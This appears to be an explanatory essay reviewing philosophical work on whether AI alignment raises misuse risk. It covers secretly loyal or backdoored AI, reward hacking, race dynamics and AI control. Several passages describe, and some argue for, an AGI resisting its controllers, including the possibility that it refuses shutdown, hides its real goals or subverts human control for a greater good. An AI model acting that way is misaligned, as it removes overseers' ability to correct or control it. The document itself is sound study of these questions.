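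In the terms of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's paper, a secretly loyal AI is well aligned, but with a target that its users don't know about. Mainly designers pose this danger, since giving a system a hidden allegiance requires control over its training. The allegiance would also be hard to discover through normal use, because the AI would behave well until it was needed.

Insiders also have the advantage of early access. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that the most advanced systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them. Some employees will have privileged access, possibly to versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets, and outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally. Stix and colleagues worry that a company whose AI speeds up its AI research could accumulate power unnoticed and eventually disrupt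 democratic institutions. They offer this as a scenario to prepare for, and the secrecy they describe makes its likelihood hard to judge.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that supervising designers closely could either reduce or increase the risk of misuse, because the supervisors might be the ones who misuse the AGI. A dictator, a corporation or a malevolent government could force engineers to retrain an AGI, even if the engineers would never have misused it. Someone might also use the same techniques to align another AGI with malicious goals, without changing the original.

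### Whether an AGI could refuse

An AGI might itself prevent misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that it would mostly succeed if it pursued a stable set of goals over long periods and resisting misuse was one of them, since it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. Existing models already resist misuse to a very limited extent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that GPT-4 refused to give answers it had learned to treat as harmful, even when its own designers asked.

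But designers can retrain an AGI that refuses, like the engineers in the imaginary company. Developers may also fail to anticipate some kinds of misuse, leaving an AGI that is obedient enough to carry out a long plan but doesn't recognise when a plan is harmful and should be refused. Someone might plant a hidden weakness during training and exploit it later. Current AI agents, which use tools and act on their own, are especially vulnerable because they give attackers more openings than a chatbot does.

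Many people also have reasons to build an AGI that doesn't resist. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, redirect it or shut it down. But anyone who gains control of a corrigible AGI can redirect it too.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that agency, an AI's tendency to pursue goals on its own, may involve a separate tradeoff. An AGI with little agency is less likely to attempt a takeover, but it has no goals of its own that could lead it to resist misuse. A more agentic AGI might refuse to help a dictator, but for similar reasons it might also refuse to let anyone switch it off.

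## Whether alignment is still worth pursuing, and how to limit misuse

If alignment techniques help people misuse AI, perhaps researchers should stop improving them. The philosopher Inchul Yum comes close to this conclusion in *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (2024). Language agents combine a language model with text files that record the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that this design would make AI easier to align. Developers could read the agent's plans, and they could state a goal in plain English instead of writing a mathematical reward, which an AI may satisfy in a way nobody intended. For example, one system rewarded for raising the bottom of a red Lego brick flipped the brick over instead of stacking it.

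### Yum's argument and Kirk-Giannini's reply

Yum accepts that language agents would make alignment easier, but thinks this is the problem, because anything that makes it easier to give AI the goals we want also makes it easier to give AI harmful goals. Armies, criminals and governments that want to control their populations have strong incentives to give AI such goals, so the number of harmful systems will probably grow. Yum concludes that language agents would probably do more harm than good.

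The existence of more harmful systems doesn't show that the harm outweighs the good. Yum gives further reasons to think it does, but calls them speculative. A bioweapon could end humanity in a single event, but no benefit of AI would guarantee humanity's survival. Harmful uses may also spread faster, because a developer of cancer-detection software has to satisfy regulators and a criminal does not. Benefits also take continual work to maintain, while some harms are very hard to undo.

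One objection is that powerful organisations can already align AI well enough for their purposes, so easier alignment would mostly help people with good intentions. Yum replies that an organisation planning to make bioweapons with AI might hesitate for fear of a mistake. If it could read the AI's plans, it might think it was safe to go ahead, even if it wasn't. This is a good reply, and it means alignment could encourage misuse just by seeming easy. Still, Yum says it would be "too rash a takeaway" to avoid language agents entirely.

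Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that malicious use is a serious risk but thinks Yum makes the wrong comparison. Yum lists good and bad things that well-aligned AI might lead to and argues that the bad may outweigh the good. But many of these outcomes would happen anyway. AI surveillance, for example, depends on advances in computer vision that we can expect whether or not anyone solves alignment. On Kirk-Giannini's view, Yum should compare how likely each outcome is under an alignment strategy with how likely it is if AI research continues without one.

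Yum's list also omits a takeover by misaligned AI, which is the main thing alignment is supposed to prevent. To establish that alignment does net harm, Yum would have to show that it adds more expected harm from misuse than it removes from takeover. Yum argues that misaligned AI often fails harmlessly, as when translation software mangles a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear a takeover are worried about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended.

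### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without alignment work there is a 20% chance of a takeover catastrophe and a 5% chance of a misuse catastrophe, and that at most one of them can happen, so we can add the probabilities. Alignment work reduces the risk of takeover to 8% but increases the risk of misuse.

| | Takeover | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment work | 20% | 5% | 25% |
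| Alignment work, smaller rise in misuse | 8% | 12% | 20% |
| Alignment work, larger rise in misuse | 8% | 20% | 28% |

Alignment is still worth it in the second row, even though it more than doubles the risk of misuse, but not in the third. It breaks even at a misuse risk of 17%, because 8% and 17% add up to the original 25%.

This assumes the two catastrophes are equally bad. If misuse were twice as bad, perhaps because a permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction, the break-even point would fall to 11%, and alignment would do net harm even in the second row. If misuse were half as bad, perhaps because people could eventually overthrow the dictatorship, the break-even point would rise to 29%.

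Because nobody knows the real numbers, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take a position between Yum and Kirk-Giannini. They think some alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, but that this alone is not enough reason to give up on alignment. Even if every technique increased that risk, alignment might still be worth pursuing, depending on how much the risks of misuse and misalignment each changed.

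Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) are more optimistic in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, an earlier report for governments and charitable foundations. They describe a "bad principal problem", in which the person or group an AI is aligned with wants to misuse it, but they still expect alignment work to be very beneficial if its supporters take precautions. They recommend that public money go to work that reduces risk the most relative to the usefulness it adds, since companies already pay for research that makes AI more useful.

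This distinction mattered for GPT-4, which OpenAI first trained to be as helpful as possible and only later to be harmless. Guest and colleagues quote a tester who posed as an anti-AI radical while using the version trained only to be helpful. It suggested assassinating leaders in AI and named them. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback in both rounds, so whether the technique made misuse easier or harder depended on what OpenAI trained the model to do.

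### Whether AGI should refuse its controllers

A sufficiently capable AGI could perhaps protect people from its controllers. But its training might be incomplete, customers want obedience, and a corrigible AGI lets whoever controls it change its goals. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest studying whether an AGI's tendency to preserve its own goals could make misuse harder, though this tendency is also one of the standard reasons to fear an AI takeover.

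In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes the character and priorities it wants its Claude models to have. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people. Since Claude usually can't verify who is asking, Anthropic wants it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and to refuse some tasks even if only one user in a million would use them to cause harm.

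Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself", and counts a seizure of power by its own employees among the most catastrophic outcomes. But it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including decisions to shut it down or retrain it. Claude may therefore refuse to join a coup but should generally not resist retraining, which leaves open the route the engineers took in the imaginary company. Anthropic can also rewrite the principles. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make them hard to amend, but notes that Anthropic doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them.

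OpenAI gives its models less room for moral judgment. Its *Model Spec* (2025) calls human safety and human rights paramount to the company's mission, and sets out a chain of command for deciding which instructions take priority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that OpenAI doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, which would rule out deliberately slanting answers through the kind of edit that apparently changed Grok.

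According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, some people who worry about takeover prefer OpenAI's approach. They reason that a model with long-term goals might conclude that it has to subvert human control for the greater good, while a model that only follows its current instructions has less reason to. The tradeoff between takeover and misuse applies here too, since the more obedient model would also be more useful to a dictator. Written principles are only evidence of what a company intends, and Lawfare points out that Anthropic has warned in its own research that people can see little of a model's inner values.

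### Friederich's alternative

Friederich proposes an AGI that no operator commands. It would contribute to human welfare and respect human rights, but be independent enough to resist anyone who tried to take it over. Friederich calls this symbiosis and compares such an AGI to an institution. Universities, for example, have norms of their own, such as organised scepticism and disinterestedness, which help them resist powerful people who want to use them. The AGI would also work somewhat like a constitutional court. Either the state or private companies could own it, as with electricity systems.

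Friederich argues against building obedient AGI first and converting it later. Copies might spread before anyone could convert them, and the people in charge might not give up their power. An AGI might also be more likely to hide its real goals if its developers demanded complete obedience, much as children are more likely to lie when adults punish them harshly.

This would be a good solution to misuse if it worked, but the AGI's goals would have to be good enough to trust without a human in command. Friederich accepts that such an AGI might develop preferences of its own, such as for certain kinds of art or market rules, and that preferences badly at odds with human welfare would lead to catastrophe. "Do what the operator wants" is also a much clearer target for engineers than "live well with humanity". Some group would have to decide which rights and norms to build in, and it could misuse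 its position before the AGI could resist.

Friederich doesn't claim that democracies should always pursue symbiosis quickly. If misalignment is the larger risk, it would be better to slow development and give researchers more time. If misuse is the larger risk, governments should probably start regulating companies now so that AGI never becomes a private tool.

### Remedies that might reduce both risks

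Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for what they call uniform improvements, measures that lower one risk without raising the other. Their main technical candidate is robustness research, which tries to keep an AI's behaviour stable when it receives unusual inputs, including those attackers write to get past its safeguards. This seems promising because it doesn't directly give anyone a new way to choose the AI's goals. But it would mainly stop misuse by users, since an engineer could still retrain the model with bad goals and make those robust too. They also note that nobody could redirect a perfectly robust system, so a bad choice of goals at the start might increase the risk of takeover.

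Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung would like a wider research programme, "worst-case AI safety", to look for ways of preventing takeover that don't give people fine-grained control over what an AI does. They also find promise in AI control, a group of methods for limiting the damage an AI can do even if it is misaligned, but think these methods are difficult to use without other drawbacks.

Another proposal is that technical alignment papers briefly state whether the technique could help irresponsible or malicious people. This would take little effort and might make researchers think about misuse earlier, but it wouldn't stop them from publishing. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that constitutional AI could make harmful systems easier to train, and published the method anyway. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with groups that work on reducing AI risk, perhaps through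 national AI safety institutes. That could keep a technique from criminals, but not from a government that wanted to misuse it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also want safety tests to cover misuse by designers and by people who steal a model, not just by users. An evaluator might, for example, retrain a copy of the model to help with a coup and record how long it took. Retraining would often be quick, since designers have so much control. It might be more useful to test the company, by finding out how many people would have to cooperate to retrain the model secretly and whether anyone else would notice.

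Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more weight on governance than on narrow technical fixes. They think social conditions affect misuse more than they affect a sudden AI takeover. Institutions can do little to stop a sufficiently powerful AI once it is trying to disempower humanity, but whether someone misuses an obedient AGI depends on who has access to it, what other resources they have, and who is watching them. The measures they favour include risk assessments by outsiders before release, clearer liability for harm, and checks on customers' identities. They recommend combining many measures because they don't expect any one to be enough.

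Outside assessment seems the most useful of these, if the assessors have comprehensive access. An assessment before public release would still come too late if someone misused the system inside the company first. Assessors also need to know what to look for. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that the EU's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without distinguishing between kinds of alignment. An auditor might therefore test for demographic bias when the danger is takeover, or the reverse.

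Liability gives a company a financial reason to protect its model from criminals. It would do much less to deter people who expected to control the courts after seizing power.

### Who should have access

A company can offer the same model on different terms to different people. For example, it might give the public a version with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and let security firms and biomedical researchers apply for a version with fewer. This would let defenders use abilities that would be dangerous if malicious people had them. It wouldn't limit what the company itself could do, and it wouldn't work if the company published the weights.

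Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see reasons for and against open weights. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so publishing the weights gives more people a chance to misuse it and makes it harder to ensure that it stays aligned. But open models also let independent researchers with little money study alignment and safety. And restricting powerful AI to a few people risks concentrating power, which could itself lead to catastrophic misuse. They don't say which effect is larger, though they think the two risks will probably conflict in some realistic cases. Guest and colleagues favour limits on open release for the most powerful models.

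Developers of open models can also filter dangerous material out of the training data instead of training the model to refuse. Jha and colleagues think filtering may serve more than one kind of alignment without making a model much less useful. Filtering still has an effect after someone downloads the weights, but a user with the missing material and enough computing power could train the model on it.

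An open-weights policy that is sensible for today's models might be reckless for AGI, because a single user could do far more harm with an AGI.

### Why the authors oppose a race to AGI

Competition makes all of these remedies harder to adopt, because a company or country that stops to test its AI may fall behind. People who want their country to race usually argue that a rival would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that alignment research can make the winner's AGI safe.

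Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that solving alignment would by itself remove only one of five catastrophic risks, takeover by misaligned AGI. People could still misuse aligned AGI. A country might start a war to stop its rival from building AGI. Rapid changes might weaken one institution after another until society collapsed. And people might gradually hand power to aligned AI systems, because anyone who refused would lose to competitors. Aligned AGI might help with these problems, but solving them also takes laws, treaties and public debate. These are slow, and the secrecy of a race would undermine them.

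A race would also make alignment harder. If AI progressed twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more powerful one replaced it. Safety tests would be less useful too, since a racing developer can't easily stop when the results are bad.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how this changes a country's incentives. Each cell in the table gives the value of an outcome to the country choosing, first according to supporters of racing and then according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

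| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3, then 5 | 0, then 0 |
| Country races | 4, then 3 | 2, then 1 |

With the first set of numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing because it is dangerous and winning may not bring dominance. They raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation has benefits of its own. With the new numbers, holding back is the best choice if the rival also holds back.

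They stress that only the order of the numbers matters. But if we take the numbers literally, we can calculate how much a country would need to trust its rival. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than one third. With the original numbers, no amount of trust would make holding back the better choice.

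One objection is that a rival may race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country can't be certain of this, and that by racing it would make its rival more likely to race. They don't say what it should do if it is certain. In 2025 they also denied that a race to AGI had begun, since governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models had open weights. That judgment could go out of date quickly.

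One of the two ways Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider to discourage a rival is deterrence, in which countries threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. This might delay such projects, but if they became secure against hacking and sabotage, only the threat of a missile strike would be left. A country that misjudged what was happening in a data centre could then start a nuclear war. Deterrence would also become less effective as better algorithms and hardware let developers build advanced AI without huge data centres.

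Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung prefer international cooperation because it could slow the race without making war more likely. Countries could agree on safety tests or limits to development, check one another's compliance, and punish violations with economic sanctions. This would not require complete trust. The Cold War shows that rivals can cooperate on some dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate how likely such an agreement is, and they note that inspections could expose sensitive information.

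A treaty between governments might still leave each of them free to use AGI against its own citizens. To protect citizens, the treaty would have to cover who controls AGI within each country, and governments may be much less willing to let foreigners inspect that.
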